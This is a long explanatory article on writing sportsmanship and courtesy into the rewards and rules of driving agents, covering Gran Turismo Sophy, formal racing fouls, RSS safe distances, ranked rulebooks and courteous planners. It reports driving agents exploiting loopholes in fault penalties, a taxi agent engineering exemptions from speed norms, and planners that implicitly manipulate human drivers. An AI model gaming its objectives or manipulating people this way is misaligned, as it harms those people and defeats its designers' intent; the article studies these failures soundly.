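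A clean pass earns the most reward, but a pass with light contact still earns more than staying behind. If the two cars were moving at almost the same speed, the agent could touch the rival for nearly a second before the pass stopped being worthwhile. If the contact sent the rival off the track, the agent would earn up to 30 points more as the gap grew from 10 to 20 metres, because the passing bonus does not depend on how the agent gains ground. The contact penalty therefore has to be larger than whatever the agent can gain by doing harm.

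Raising it has a cost when the agent is defending. Suppose the rival tries to pass and the agent can either give way, losing 60 points, or hold its line and keep its place. If holding the line leads to a collision with probability p, and a collision costs C points in total, holding the line is better when

p × C < 60

With C at 30 points, the agent should never give way. With C at 300, it should give way whenever the risk of a collision is above 20 per cent, and with C at 3,000, whenever the risk is above 2 per cent. The same calculation applies to attempting a pass. If the penalty is large enough and the agent is at all uncertain about what others will do, it does best to stay away from them, much like the agent that pulled over.

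The formula also suggests that skill matters, because an agent that can run alongside another car without touching it has a low p and can hold its line under a penalty that would make a clumsier agent give way. The any-collision penalty no longer made the agent timid when Sony AI brought it back. The team similarly credits larger neural networks, better learning algorithms and better training scenarios, which had made the agent more competent in traffic.

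The researchers had also changed how the agent perceived other cars. One early version measured distances along a fan of up to two dozen rays, which left blind spots and did not directly show whether the car in front was slowing down. Another divided the space around the agent into cells and could miss a car that shared a cell with a closer one. The final version listed the nearby cars in order, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each. Some of the earlier agents' apparent bad manners or excessive caution may have come from not knowing what the other cars were doing.

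### Removing the penalties

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the October agent without some of them. They raced four copies of each altered agent against four copies of the October agent for seven laps at Sarthe, and averaged the results of ten races for each trained agent. They recorded the team's points, where 19.5 would be a tie, and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how many penalties stewards might give.

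The agent became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of the collision penalty. Test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsporting both when it lacked only the any-collision penalty and when it lacked all three penalties. The first result is more informative because it shows that the selective penalties for rear-end and unsporting collisions were not enough without the cruder any-collision penalty. This fits the team's earlier experience with loopholes.

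In a separate comparison, the team found that the passing bonus was important to the agent's score. Both halves of the trade-off were needed, at least on this track.

### Who the agent trained against

Under the same reward function, the agent's sportsmanship varied greatly with the cars it trained against. Self-play was not enough, because the agent's copies never braked earlier than it expected. A human driver might, and the agent could then hit them from behind. Even a small bump at the wrong moment can make the car in front lose control.

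Wurman and colleagues therefore mixed the game's built-in drivers with earlier agents chosen partly for their good behaviour. Sony AI describes an experiment that compared this mixture with two alternatives. The researchers trained five agents from scratch with each set of opponents and raced them against the October agent in the same four-against-four format.

Agents trained only against the built-in drivers were too aggressive. They caused many collisions and had middling scores, because the built-in drivers were too alike to prepare them for other opponents. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept their distance and were not very competitive. Their opponents had raised p in the formula above. Agents trained with the mixture did best on both points and collisions.

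This is probably the most important result for anyone designing a reward, because it means you can't tell from reading a reward function whether it will produce polite or rude driving. That also depends on who else is on the track. However, each group had only five training runs, and the test opponents were copies of Sophy rather than people. More runs would have taken a lot of hardware and time, since training a single agent to race in traffic occupied 21 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days.

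Even a good mixture of opponents leaves out some situations. In a slingshot pass, for example, a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce its air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. This may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all, and if the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left. With help from a retired Gran Turismo competitor, the researchers identified such situations and staged many variations of them, sometimes using simple controllers to keep an opponent on a chosen line.

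The staging left one gap, because the agent and the opponents it trained with always knew where the cars behind them were. Wurman and colleagues point out that the agent therefore had no chance to learn to exploit human blind spots. Presumably it had no chance to learn to allow for them either, as a considerate driver would.

### Choosing the agent that would race

The team saved thousands of versions of the agent during training and had to pick from them. Even after the scores stopped improving, one version might be slightly better at slipstream passes and the next slightly better in a tight sequence of corners.

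Software first selected the versions of Sophy with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and time off the track. These ran standard tests, such as race starts, and a human committee reviewed the rankings, plots and videos. The committee chose a small group that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. After a round-robin tournament among them, it chose again, looking for versions that could beat the human drivers with few penalties. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital then raced against the finalists, and the team considered their subjective reports.

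The start at Sarthe was particularly difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight chicane, a quick left-right sequence of corners. Eight copies of Sophy might get through it fairly smoothly, but with humans in the field the start was always chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping. The team tried many variations of the reward to find an agent that its test drivers would accept there and that would not lose too many places. In October, the team used one version of the agent for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

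Human judgment entered the process twice, when the designers adjusted the reward in response to complaints and when they chose among the trained agents, so the reward formula alone did not produce the conduct that the stewards saw. One referee thought that this much human guidance made the achievement less impressive. In the *Peer Review File*, Wurman and colleagues answered that human judgment was necessary because nobody had specified sportsmanship precisely, and that the same would be true of other AI systems that must respect social norms. Their experience supports this for their own project, but it does not rule out that a better reward, or a larger set of judged collisions, could have reduced the need for a committee.

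### The two events

The human team won the July event 86 points to 70 over three races, the last of which, at Sarthe, counted double. Sophy finished first in two, but the race at Sarthe exposed its weaknesses in high-speed traffic, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Before the October rematch, Sophy's developers enlarged its neural network, improved its training scenarios and opponents, and made small changes to the reward. Sophy then won 104 points to 52 and took the top two places in every race.

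Sony AI's 2022 post gives the total penalty count for the July event, while Wurman and colleagues give the count for one October race, at Sarthe, which had the most incidents of the three races.

| | Sophy | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| July, all races: points | 70 | 86 |
| July, all races: collision infractions | 2, plus 1 warning | 1 |
| October, all races: points | 104 | 52 |
| October, Sarthe only: penalties for contact | 2 | 1, plus 2 warnings |

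Sophy received one more penalty for contact than the humans in each count, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Testers had predicted that stewards would disqualify Sophy's predecessors, but the stewards did not disqualify Sophy, and its record was close to that of four elite players. These results don't suggest that it drove more cleanly than they did, and its wide winning margin in October is evidence of speed and tactics more than of sportsmanship.

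The agent's behaviour in July is also hard to place on a single scale from timid to aggressive. It had more collision infractions than the humans, yet Wurman and colleagues told the referees that it had been timid around other cars. At Sarthe it once slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the human drivers, pass. An agent can evidently give way too easily in one situation and cause a collision in another, and it would be hard to correct both by adjusting a single number such as the weight on the any-collision penalty.

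In the October race at Sarthe, the copy of Sophy that started at the front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, but recovered to win. The same drivers afterwards ran a friendly rematch in which Sophy used its starting version throughout, with similar results.

### How far the case goes

Sophy had information that no driver of a real car has. It received exact data on nearby cars, including those behind it, although it perceived each as a single point and did not know which way the car was facing. It also reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 that Wurman and colleagues cite for professional athletes. When they retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still beat the best human lap times in solo driving. Slower reactions might matter more in traffic, where it has to respond when another car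 brakes early.

Sophy was also faster than the human drivers. In solo time trials in July, it beat three leading players by between 0.2 and 1.8 seconds a lap. J. Christian Gerdes, who signed his referee's report on the first manuscript, wrote that a car that much faster does not need much skill at passing, because once it gets in front it stays there. He suggested racing slower versions of Sophy whose lap times matched the humans'. This would also have tested sportsmanship better, since evenly matched cars spend longer side by side. Wurman and colleagues replied that in October the human drivers could not get away from Sophy, which was always close behind them and trying to pass. That answers part of the criticism, but evenly matched races would still have revealed more.

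The evidence also comes from two events with three races each, on the same three tracks and against the same four people. All four were experts, who brake late and consistently and know what to expect from a rival. Beginners would probably surprise the agent more often. Because the races took place in a game, nobody risked injury or having to pay for a damaged car, risks that affect how real racers treat each other.

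### Later versions of Sophy

The team has since returned to the idea of attributing fault. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward of a more recent Sophy, which served as the benchmark for rewards written by language models. One term is a "complex penalty" meant to determine which car caused a collision. If the agent is at fault, the penalty depends on the square of the difference in velocity. The designers also kept a constant penalty for any collision, so an agent that fools the fault rule is still penalised. The structure is much the same as in 2021, but the rule for deciding which collisions draw the extra penalty is more elaborate.

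The off-course penalty also changed. Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent only when at least three tyres were out of bounds, whereas the reward that Ma and colleagues describe penalises it as soon as one tyre is off the course. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) found that the original Sophy tended to choose too aggressive a route because it could keep the car stable on the simulated grass. The three-tyre rule may have contributed to this by letting two tyres cross the line without penalty.

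Lee and colleagues addressed the problem of privileged information with an agent for Gran Turismo 7 that drives from a small camera image and sensors on its own car. During training, the part of the system that predicts future reward could still use exact data about the track and the other cars, but the part that drives could not. The researchers tested the agent in four-lap races on three tracks, starting it last behind 19 built-in drivers. It consistently won, by margins comparable to or better than those of a former world champion in the same situation.

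The camera-based agent's record on contact was mixed. The researchers measured sportsmanship by the time the agent spent touching other cars. They chose the saved version with the largest winning margin among those whose contact time was below the champion's worst. At Sarthe, the chosen version still spent more time in contact than the champion did over the full set of races. A version of Sophy with exact information about its opponents had less contact there than the camera-based agent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Sophy's more precise perception, which helped it avoid collisions at the first corner.

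Contact time is easy to measure, but it does not record who caused the contact or whether a steward would have objected. The agent also trained and raced only against built-in drivers. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained this way caused many collisions when they raced other opponents. The camera-based agent might well do the same against humans, and Lee and colleagues leave head-to-head races with top human drivers to future work. The agent could not see behind itself because they had covered the rear-view mirror in the image. This probably mattered little, since it started last and spent its races overtaking, but it would matter more if faster cars were trying to pass.

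Sophy first appeared in the commercial game Gran Turismo 7 in a limited release in February 2023, and GT Sophy 3.0 followed in December 2025. In a retrospective on the project, Sony AI calls sportsmanship its hardest problem. Version 2.1, from March 2025, could drive well over 500 cars, and the company trained it to be more sporting and to have a more varied racing temperament. The retrospective gives no collision or penalty figures for any released version, so it is unclear how much their conduct has improved. Ma and colleagues note that human experts typically still judge whether agents intended for release drive in a sporting way.

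## Simulations in which the norm is written as an explicit rule

Sophy's developers tried to write rules for who was at fault in a collision, but their agents found loopholes in every version. In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) defined only two fouls, both by a car defending its position. They then simulated short races between cars that took these definitions into account when planning.

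### Two fouls by a defending car

Both definitions use a test for blocking. Let B(t) be true if, at time t, the defender is ahead of the attacker and their positions across the track differ by at most 1.8 metres, the width of a car.

The one-motion rule lets the defender move across to block only once. The defender breaks it if there are four moments, in order, such that

¬B(t₁) ∧ B(t₂) ∧ ¬B(t₃) ∧ B(t₄)

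where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, the attacker has a clear path, the defender blocks it, the attacker finds another clear path, and the defender blocks that one too.

The enough-space rule stops the defender from cutting across a faster car at the edge of the track. The defender breaks it if there are two moments, in order, such that

¬B(t₁) ∧ F(t₁) ∧ E(t₁) ∧ B(t₂)

Here F is true if the attacker is more than 1.5 metres per second faster, and E is true if it is within a car's width of the edge.

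These formulas depend on where the cars are, not on which car moved. Suppose the defender drives straight while an attacker to one side tucks in behind it, pulls out and tucks in again. That sequence meets the formula for a one-motion foul, although the defender has done nothing a steward would penalise. An attacker could weave deliberately to make the defender incur a foul. The FIA's rule avoids this problem by counting the defender's own changes of direction, but then someone has to decide which changes were meant to defend the position.

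### A race as a two-level game

Each simulated race lasts six seconds, and a program plans it at two levels. At the upper level, the cars take turns over three rounds choosing to be one metre to the left or right of the centre line, which gives only 64 possible sequences. The program explores these with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many sequences and returns most often to those that have gone well. It looks for each car's best choice, assuming that the rival will also choose well.

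At the lower level, the program works out the paths the cars would drive for a given sequence of choices. It improves one car's path while holding the other's fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until neither path changes. The cars' centres must stay at least 1.8 metres apart, which rules out collisions. The program then checks the paths for fouls and scores them. Huang and colleagues needed two levels because a foul depends on the whole path and either happens or doesn't. A method that improves a path by small adjustments would therefore have no way to detect that the path was close to a foul.

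The cars do not learn from experience, but their score plays the same role as a reward function. For the defender it is

U = 1.1 × own progress − attacker's progress − 15 × foul

where foul is 1 if the defender broke the rule and 0 otherwise. The attacker's score has no foul term, only a small penalty for inconsistent choices.

Huang and colleagues ran the races from 50 random starting positions and varied which car knew the rule. A car that did not know it planned as if fouls cost nothing. The attacker always assumed that the defender knew as much as it did. These are the average results on a straight:

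| Who knows the rule | One-motion rule: attacker finishes | Violation rate | Enough-space rule: attacker finishes | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither car | 2.10 m behind | 4% | 2.10 m behind | 16% |
| Both cars | 4.27 m ahead | 0% | 1.46 m ahead | 0% |
| Attacker only | 2.10 m behind | 94% | 2.10 m behind | 36% |
| Defender only | 2.10 m behind | 0% | 0.52 m behind | 0% |

The pattern was the same in a corner. Under the one-motion rule, the attacker finished 2.50 metres ahead when both cars were given the rule and 1.96 metres behind otherwise.

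The top row shows why counting violations can mislead. When neither car was given the one-motion rule, the defender rarely broke it, because the attacker predicted that the defender would answer any move with a second block, and so stayed behind. The low violation rate makes this race look almost perfectly fair, but the attacker finished just as far back as it did against a defender that broke the rule nearly all the time.

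The bottom row shows that a defender's obedience may not be enough either. The defender would have left the second path open, but the attacker did not expect this and never tried that path. The one-motion rule helped the attacker only when the attacker could count on the defender to obey. Under the enough-space rule, however, an attacker that kept its lane sometimes got past without knowing why the defender had left room.

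### When breaking the rule would pay

On the straight, the defender ends up 2.10 metres ahead if it breaks the one-motion rule and 4.27 metres behind if it obeys, a difference of about 6.4 metres. Leaving aside the slight extra weight on its own progress, the defender would gain about 6.4 points by breaking the rule but incur a 15-point penalty, so it obeys.

The race is short, which helps keep the gain from a foul below the 15-point penalty. In the race that Huang and colleagues illustrate, the attacker drives at 12 metres per second and the defender at 10, so over six seconds a successful block is worth roughly 12 metres at most. In a longer race, an attacker that had got past would pull away by another two metres every second, while a blocked one would stay where it was. Starting from the average swing of 6.4 metres, the gain would exceed the penalty after about four more seconds, so a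 defender that planned a little over ten seconds ahead would do better to commit the foul. Because the foul term is either 0 or 1, any further blocks in the same race would add no penalty.

A designer could raise the penalty to a thousand points or make the rule a hard constraint. Either is safer here than a huge collision penalty was for Sophy, because a defender can nearly always avoid making a second block but cannot always avoid being hit. However, mistakes in the definition do more harm when the penalty is stricter. A defender that would lose a thousand points for a foul would have to give way to the weaving attacker described above.

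The study leaves out much of what makes sportsmanship difficult. It has only two cars, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search scales poorly to more players or longer sequences of choices. Only the defender can commit a foul. The cars cannot touch, so nobody has to decide who caused a contact. Huang and colleagues use the same formula to define, penalise and count fouls, and no steward or racing driver reviewed the results, so the zeros in the table show only that the planner works.

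*Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) gives duties to both cars. An attacker gains the right of way once it is close enough behind the defender and far enough to one side. The defender must then leave a set width on that side, provided the space was there when the attacker gained the right. The attacker remains responsible for avoiding a collision. These rules are closer to the FIA's guidance, in which the right to room also depends on how far alongside the attacker is, although the researchers describe them as a simplification.

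### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to formalise reasonable driving on the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They began with the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, given some assumptions about what other drivers might reasonably do. It does not aim to guarantee that the car is never in a crash, because no car in traffic can meet that standard. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it.

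Five common-sense rules underlie the model:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The third rule means, for example, that a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

To assign blame, RSS defines a safe distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the required response depends on which became too short last. Two cars side by side are already too close along the lane, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other. Both must then stop moving sideways towards each other, and a car that is holding its lane already complies. When one car follows another, the danger begins when the gap becomes too short, and the car behind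 must brake. Each driver is allowed a short time to respond, and a driver who did not respond as required is responsible for the crash.

Unlike a typical reward function, RSS assigns responsibility based on the moment when the danger began. Suppose a car cuts in five metres ahead of another, which then hits it from behind. Sophy's rear-end penalty would fall on the car behind, but under RSS the car that cut in is responsible because its sideways movement created the danger.

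Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions can occur if all road users respond as RSS requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used theorem-proving software to verify the part about cars in the same lane. However, RSS does not assign blame for every crash. If a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one, the driver behind may see the stationary car too late and hit it. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision.

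The RSS rules act as a constraint and carry no reward. Reinforcement learning can still optimize for comfort and progress, but the rules limit the acceleration and braking commands the car may carry out.

### How large a gap is reasonable

The safe following distance is the gap that would still prevent a collision if the car in front braked as hard as the model allows for. It is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

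or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the hardest the car behind might accelerate before it responds. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

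For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the gap is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. This assumes a response time of one second, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. These assumed values are close to the starting values Intel suggests for its open-source RSS software. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes 4 and 8 m/s² as a rule of thumb from German driving schools. It also describes a common German habit of leaving a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which would be 36 metres here.

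The next table shows how the gap at this speed depends on the assumptions. The last column gives the number of five-metre cars one lane could carry each hour if every driver kept that gap.

| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 63 m | 1,070 |
| Car in front might brake at 12 m/s² | 71 m | 950 |
| Car behind does not accelerate before it responds | 45 m | 1,440 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² | 34 m | 1,840 |
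| Car behind also brakes at 8 m/s² | 30 m | 2,080 |
| German habit | 36 m | 1,760 |

If a car leaves 63 metres in traffic where others leave 36 or less, other drivers will move into the space, and the car will have to drop back each time. Merging is even harder, because the car needs a safe gap both in front and behind. When all the cars are travelling at the same speed, this takes about 130 metres, including the car's own length. Even at 5 metres per second, the pace of slow city traffic, each gap would be about 13 metres. A car with these settings might wait a long time for a space unless another driver made one.

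Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not want such cautious driving. They rejected one safety assumption because it would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, and motorway drivers often leave much less. Yet the values in the worked example give a gap of 111 metres at that speed. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that a model of this sort can prevent crashes while maintaining normal traffic flow, but this is plausible only with much less cautious values. Intel warns that a car will be unable to take part in dense traffic if the two braking rates are too far apart.

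Some of the excess comes from assuming that the car behind might accelerate hard just as the one in front brakes. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced this assumption with the rear car's actual acceleration a moment earlier and added a minimum gap for stopped traffic. They tested both versions on 6,146 recorded episodes of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near crashes. The modified version allowed higher average speeds and smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near crashes less severe. Intel had considered a similar change for when the driver does not intend to speed up, but left it out of its software, partly because a legal minimum gap would apply whatever the driver intended.

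In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that a car may have much less freedom to manoeuvre if it allows for worst-case uncertainty about its own state, the road and the weather. In some situations, it could not guarantee safety at all.

RSS usefully reduces the question of what a reasonable driver expects to a few numbers, but it doesn't supply their values. Observing human drivers doesn't settle the values either, because people often break the rules they have. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded driving with the German rule on safe distances and found that drivers violated it by around 10 per cent on average. Someone therefore has to choose between the gap people keep and the gap they ought to keep. Mobileye says each jurisdiction could adjust RSS to its own driving culture, with larger gaps in one country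 and a closer fit with local traffic in another.

RSS also covers only part of good manners. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as requiring drivers to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. A driver who never lets anyone merge from a side road can comply, as long as the others have no right of way and nobody gets dangerously close. Safe distances for the road also make no sense in a race. With the values above, the attacker on Huang and colleagues' straight would have to stay 35 metres behind the defender instead of starting 2.5 metres behind.

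Researchers still build on the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for instance, uses it to classify traffic situations as safe or dangerous.

### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

RSS gives little guidance on what to do when following one rule means breaking another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with the method the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speeding rule might multiply the time spent over the limit by the excess speed, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly and as little as possible. A rulebook then ranks the rules. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule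 it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The car can wait for the road to widen, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line to give the cyclist 1.5 metres of room. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
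|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 3 s | 0 |

If keeping clearance ranks first, the car will not squeeze past. It waits if staying on its side of the line ranks above avoiding delay, and crosses the line if the order is reversed. If the rulebook ranks the line first, delay second and clearance last, the car squeezes past. Avoiding collisions ranks above all three, so a car that would otherwise cross the line waits if there is oncoming traffic.

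A weighted sum, by contrast, might give 10 penalty points for each metre of missing clearance, 1 for each second over the line and 0.2 for each second of delay. Squeezing past then adds 7 points, crossing adds 3 and waiting adds 4, so the car crosses. If the delay were only 10 seconds, waiting would add 2 points and the car would wait, which seems sensible. But if oncoming traffic ruled out crossing and the delay grew beyond 35 seconds, the car would squeeze past the cyclist. With clearance ranked first, no delay could make it do that. The drawback of ranking is that a car that ranks the line above delay would follow the cyclist for an hour rather than cross the line for three seconds.

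Rulebooks let designers compromise by giving several rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum. The car could then weigh the line rule against delay while clearance keeps priority over both. Designers can also leave some rules unranked where they don't mind which takes priority. A regional rulebook can add priorities to a shared one, or add new rules at the bottom, without reversing any of the shared rulebook's preferences.

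Censi and colleagues used nuTonomy's planning software to test a case much like the cyclist's, but with a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when the order was reversed.

Another of their tests shows how much the order of the rules can matter. They made the software register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the vehicle there was slightly further away and the impact would be slower. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving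 the wrong way, which was a harder crash. Many people would object to that choice, but the rulebook at least makes it explicit.

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities like these should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers. That would be a large task, because covering all driving in Massachusetts or Singapore might take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, compared with the 15 or so that nuTonomy's cars used.

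More recent rankings still include little about manners. The agent that Abouelazm and colleagues trained in 2026 ranks safety first, then the risk of a collision, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It shows consideration for others only by keeping clear of them. Applied strictly, this order would also keep the car behind the cyclist, since lane keeping ranks above progress. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, allows the order to vary with the situation, because hesitation that is harmless on a quiet road can confuse other drivers at a busy junction. It starts from a default ranking and swaps priorities between groups of rules to match people's preferences among recorded drives.

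### Arguing over which norm applies

A ranking settles which rule wins, but an agent sometimes also has to determine whether a rule applies at all. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) has a learning agent take advice from several stakeholders, who might include the user, the police and the manufacturer. Each advisor contributes arguments for or against applying a norm in the current situation. Some arguments counter others, and a logical reasoning program works out which ones to accept. The agent then learns from the result as well as from its ordinary reward.

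Alcaraz tests the design in simulated taxi environments, and the norms in the thesis include a ban on speeding. As an invented example, suppose a taxi is carrying a passenger who urgently needs a hospital. The police advisor argues that the speed limit applies. The passenger's advisor replies that the emergency justifies an exception. The police advisor answers that children are leaving a school on this road. No argument counters this one, so it defeats the exception and the speed limit applies. On an empty road, the police advisor could not make the argument about the school, so the exception would stand and the taxi could speed.

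A person can follow the reasons for a verdict and dispute them, which is an advantage over a single penalty for speeding. But somebody has to supply the arguments and decide which attack which. Alcaraz offers an algorithm that extracts them from data, although arguments drawn from past decisions will reproduce any bad judgment in those decisions.

Exceptions create a loophole that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent may deliberately bring about the conditions that exempt it from a norm. For example, a taxi that earns more by driving fast might learn to prefer passengers with emergencies, so that its speeding technically violates no norm. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance in reinforcement learning, but a designer still has to decide which ways of escaping a norm are legitimate.

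### Traffic rules in training

Some rules also require an agent to look further ahead than its planner does. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road shortly before a no-overtaking sign. Every path the planner considers may be legal for the next few seconds, but by the time the sign comes within range, the car may have no room to finish the pass or drop back. The study combines reinforcement learning with a ranked rulebook in which the overtaking rule is second and the rule that mainly concerns traffic efficiency is last.

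Dagda, Asodia and colleagues tested parts of the UK Highway Code as a reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (November 2026). Their model takes a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. It then trained further on a reward for obeying three rules: on speed for the conditions, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each rule that applies scores +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it does not. The reward averages these scores, adds a small bonus for the share of rules obeyed and subtracts a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

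The best training method raised the share of rule checks that the model passed from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent on about 3,600 test images, but the gains varied widely between rules. After imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, and after training on the rules it always did. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. The automated driver it imitated had broken that rule, so closer imitation would not have helped. The score for following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1, probably because a safe gap also depends on what the car in front does.

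The way the rules are converted into numbers is open to question. Failing to slow for a child and driving slightly too fast for the conditions both score −1, whereas a rulebook could rank the rule about the child higher and measure how serious each breach was. The required following distance also uses only the largest of several adjustments for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle, so a car in fog on a wet road needs no more space than it would for the worse of the two conditions alone.

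The test has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' races, because the checks that supplied the reward also measured the result. Dagda and colleagues also ran it on recorded images, so no other driver could respond to the model. This matters because the version that obeyed the rules best also drove more cautiously. On straight stretches, it braked in 38.7 per cent of cases and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent and about 10 per cent for the other two trained versions. A driver following it might have found some of that braking unnecessary, but none of the three rules accounts for the car behind.

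## Courtesy and regard for others, measured from human driving

Some researchers add other drivers' interests, including those of the driver behind, directly to the reward. They estimate those interests, and how much weight people give them, from recordings of human driving. Much of this work responded to cars that had become good at predicting people and had started to exploit those predictions.

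### Planning around people's reactions

Planners for automated cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built one that also predicts how a human driver will react to whatever the car does. It looks for the plan u that maximises

R(u, h(u))

where R is the car's own reward and h(u) is the human's predicted reaction to the plan.

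To predict a human driver's reactions, the planner needs a reward function for that driver. Sadigh and colleagues inferred one from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver's behaviour roughly maximises the reward. The recordings came from a driving simulator, according to *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the lane boundaries, and the method found the weights.

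If a car changing lanes treats a nearby human driver as a moving obstacle that never slows down, it plans conservatively and merges behind. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. It also blocked two lanes to make a human move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first, though nobody had coded these tactics. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car inches forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will let it through.

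The planner makes no distinction between backing up to let someone go, which is polite, and cutting in to make them brake, which usually isn't. It uses both to get a useful reaction. It can even cut in safely because the human wants to avoid a crash. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) points out that a car optimising its own reward in this way can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver. Improving the predictions does not solve the problem, because a more accurate model of people would make the car better at manipulating them.

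One response, *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), has the car maximise the two drivers' combined reward when each must move into the other's lane on a short stretch of road. Another was to keep the car's own objective but penalise it for the trouble it causes others.

### A charge for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed such a charge, which they call a courtesy term. Anca Dragan worked on both this study and the 2016 planner. Sun and colleagues write the objective as a cost, so lower is better:

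C = C(self) + λ · C(courtesy)

C(courtesy) = max(0, C(human) − C(baseline))

C(self) covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and goal. C(human) is the human driver's cost when they react as well as possible to the car's plan, and C(baseline) is what that cost would have been if the car had behaved otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C(human) and C(baseline) counts in the car's planning.

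Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human's penalty is 2 points when driving undisturbed and 7 when braking for the car, so the inconvenience is 5 points. Merging ahead reduces the car's own penalty by 3 points. A car with λ = 0.5 adds 2.5 points for the inconvenience and merges ahead, while a car with λ = 1 adds 5 and does better to wait.

In simulations, as Sun and colleagues raised λ, the car left a larger gap when it merged in front of the human, until the human no longer had to brake. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left across the human's path, while the courteous one waited in the middle until the human had passed.

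Unlike the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited, the courtesy term penalises a car for making someone else brake. It also measures outcomes, as they advise, without prescribing how the car should be considerate.

### Choosing the baseline

How much inconvenience a car causes depends on what we assume it would have done otherwise. Sun and colleagues tried three such assumptions in a case where a human driver wants to turn right and an automated car is approaching from the driver's left, going straight.

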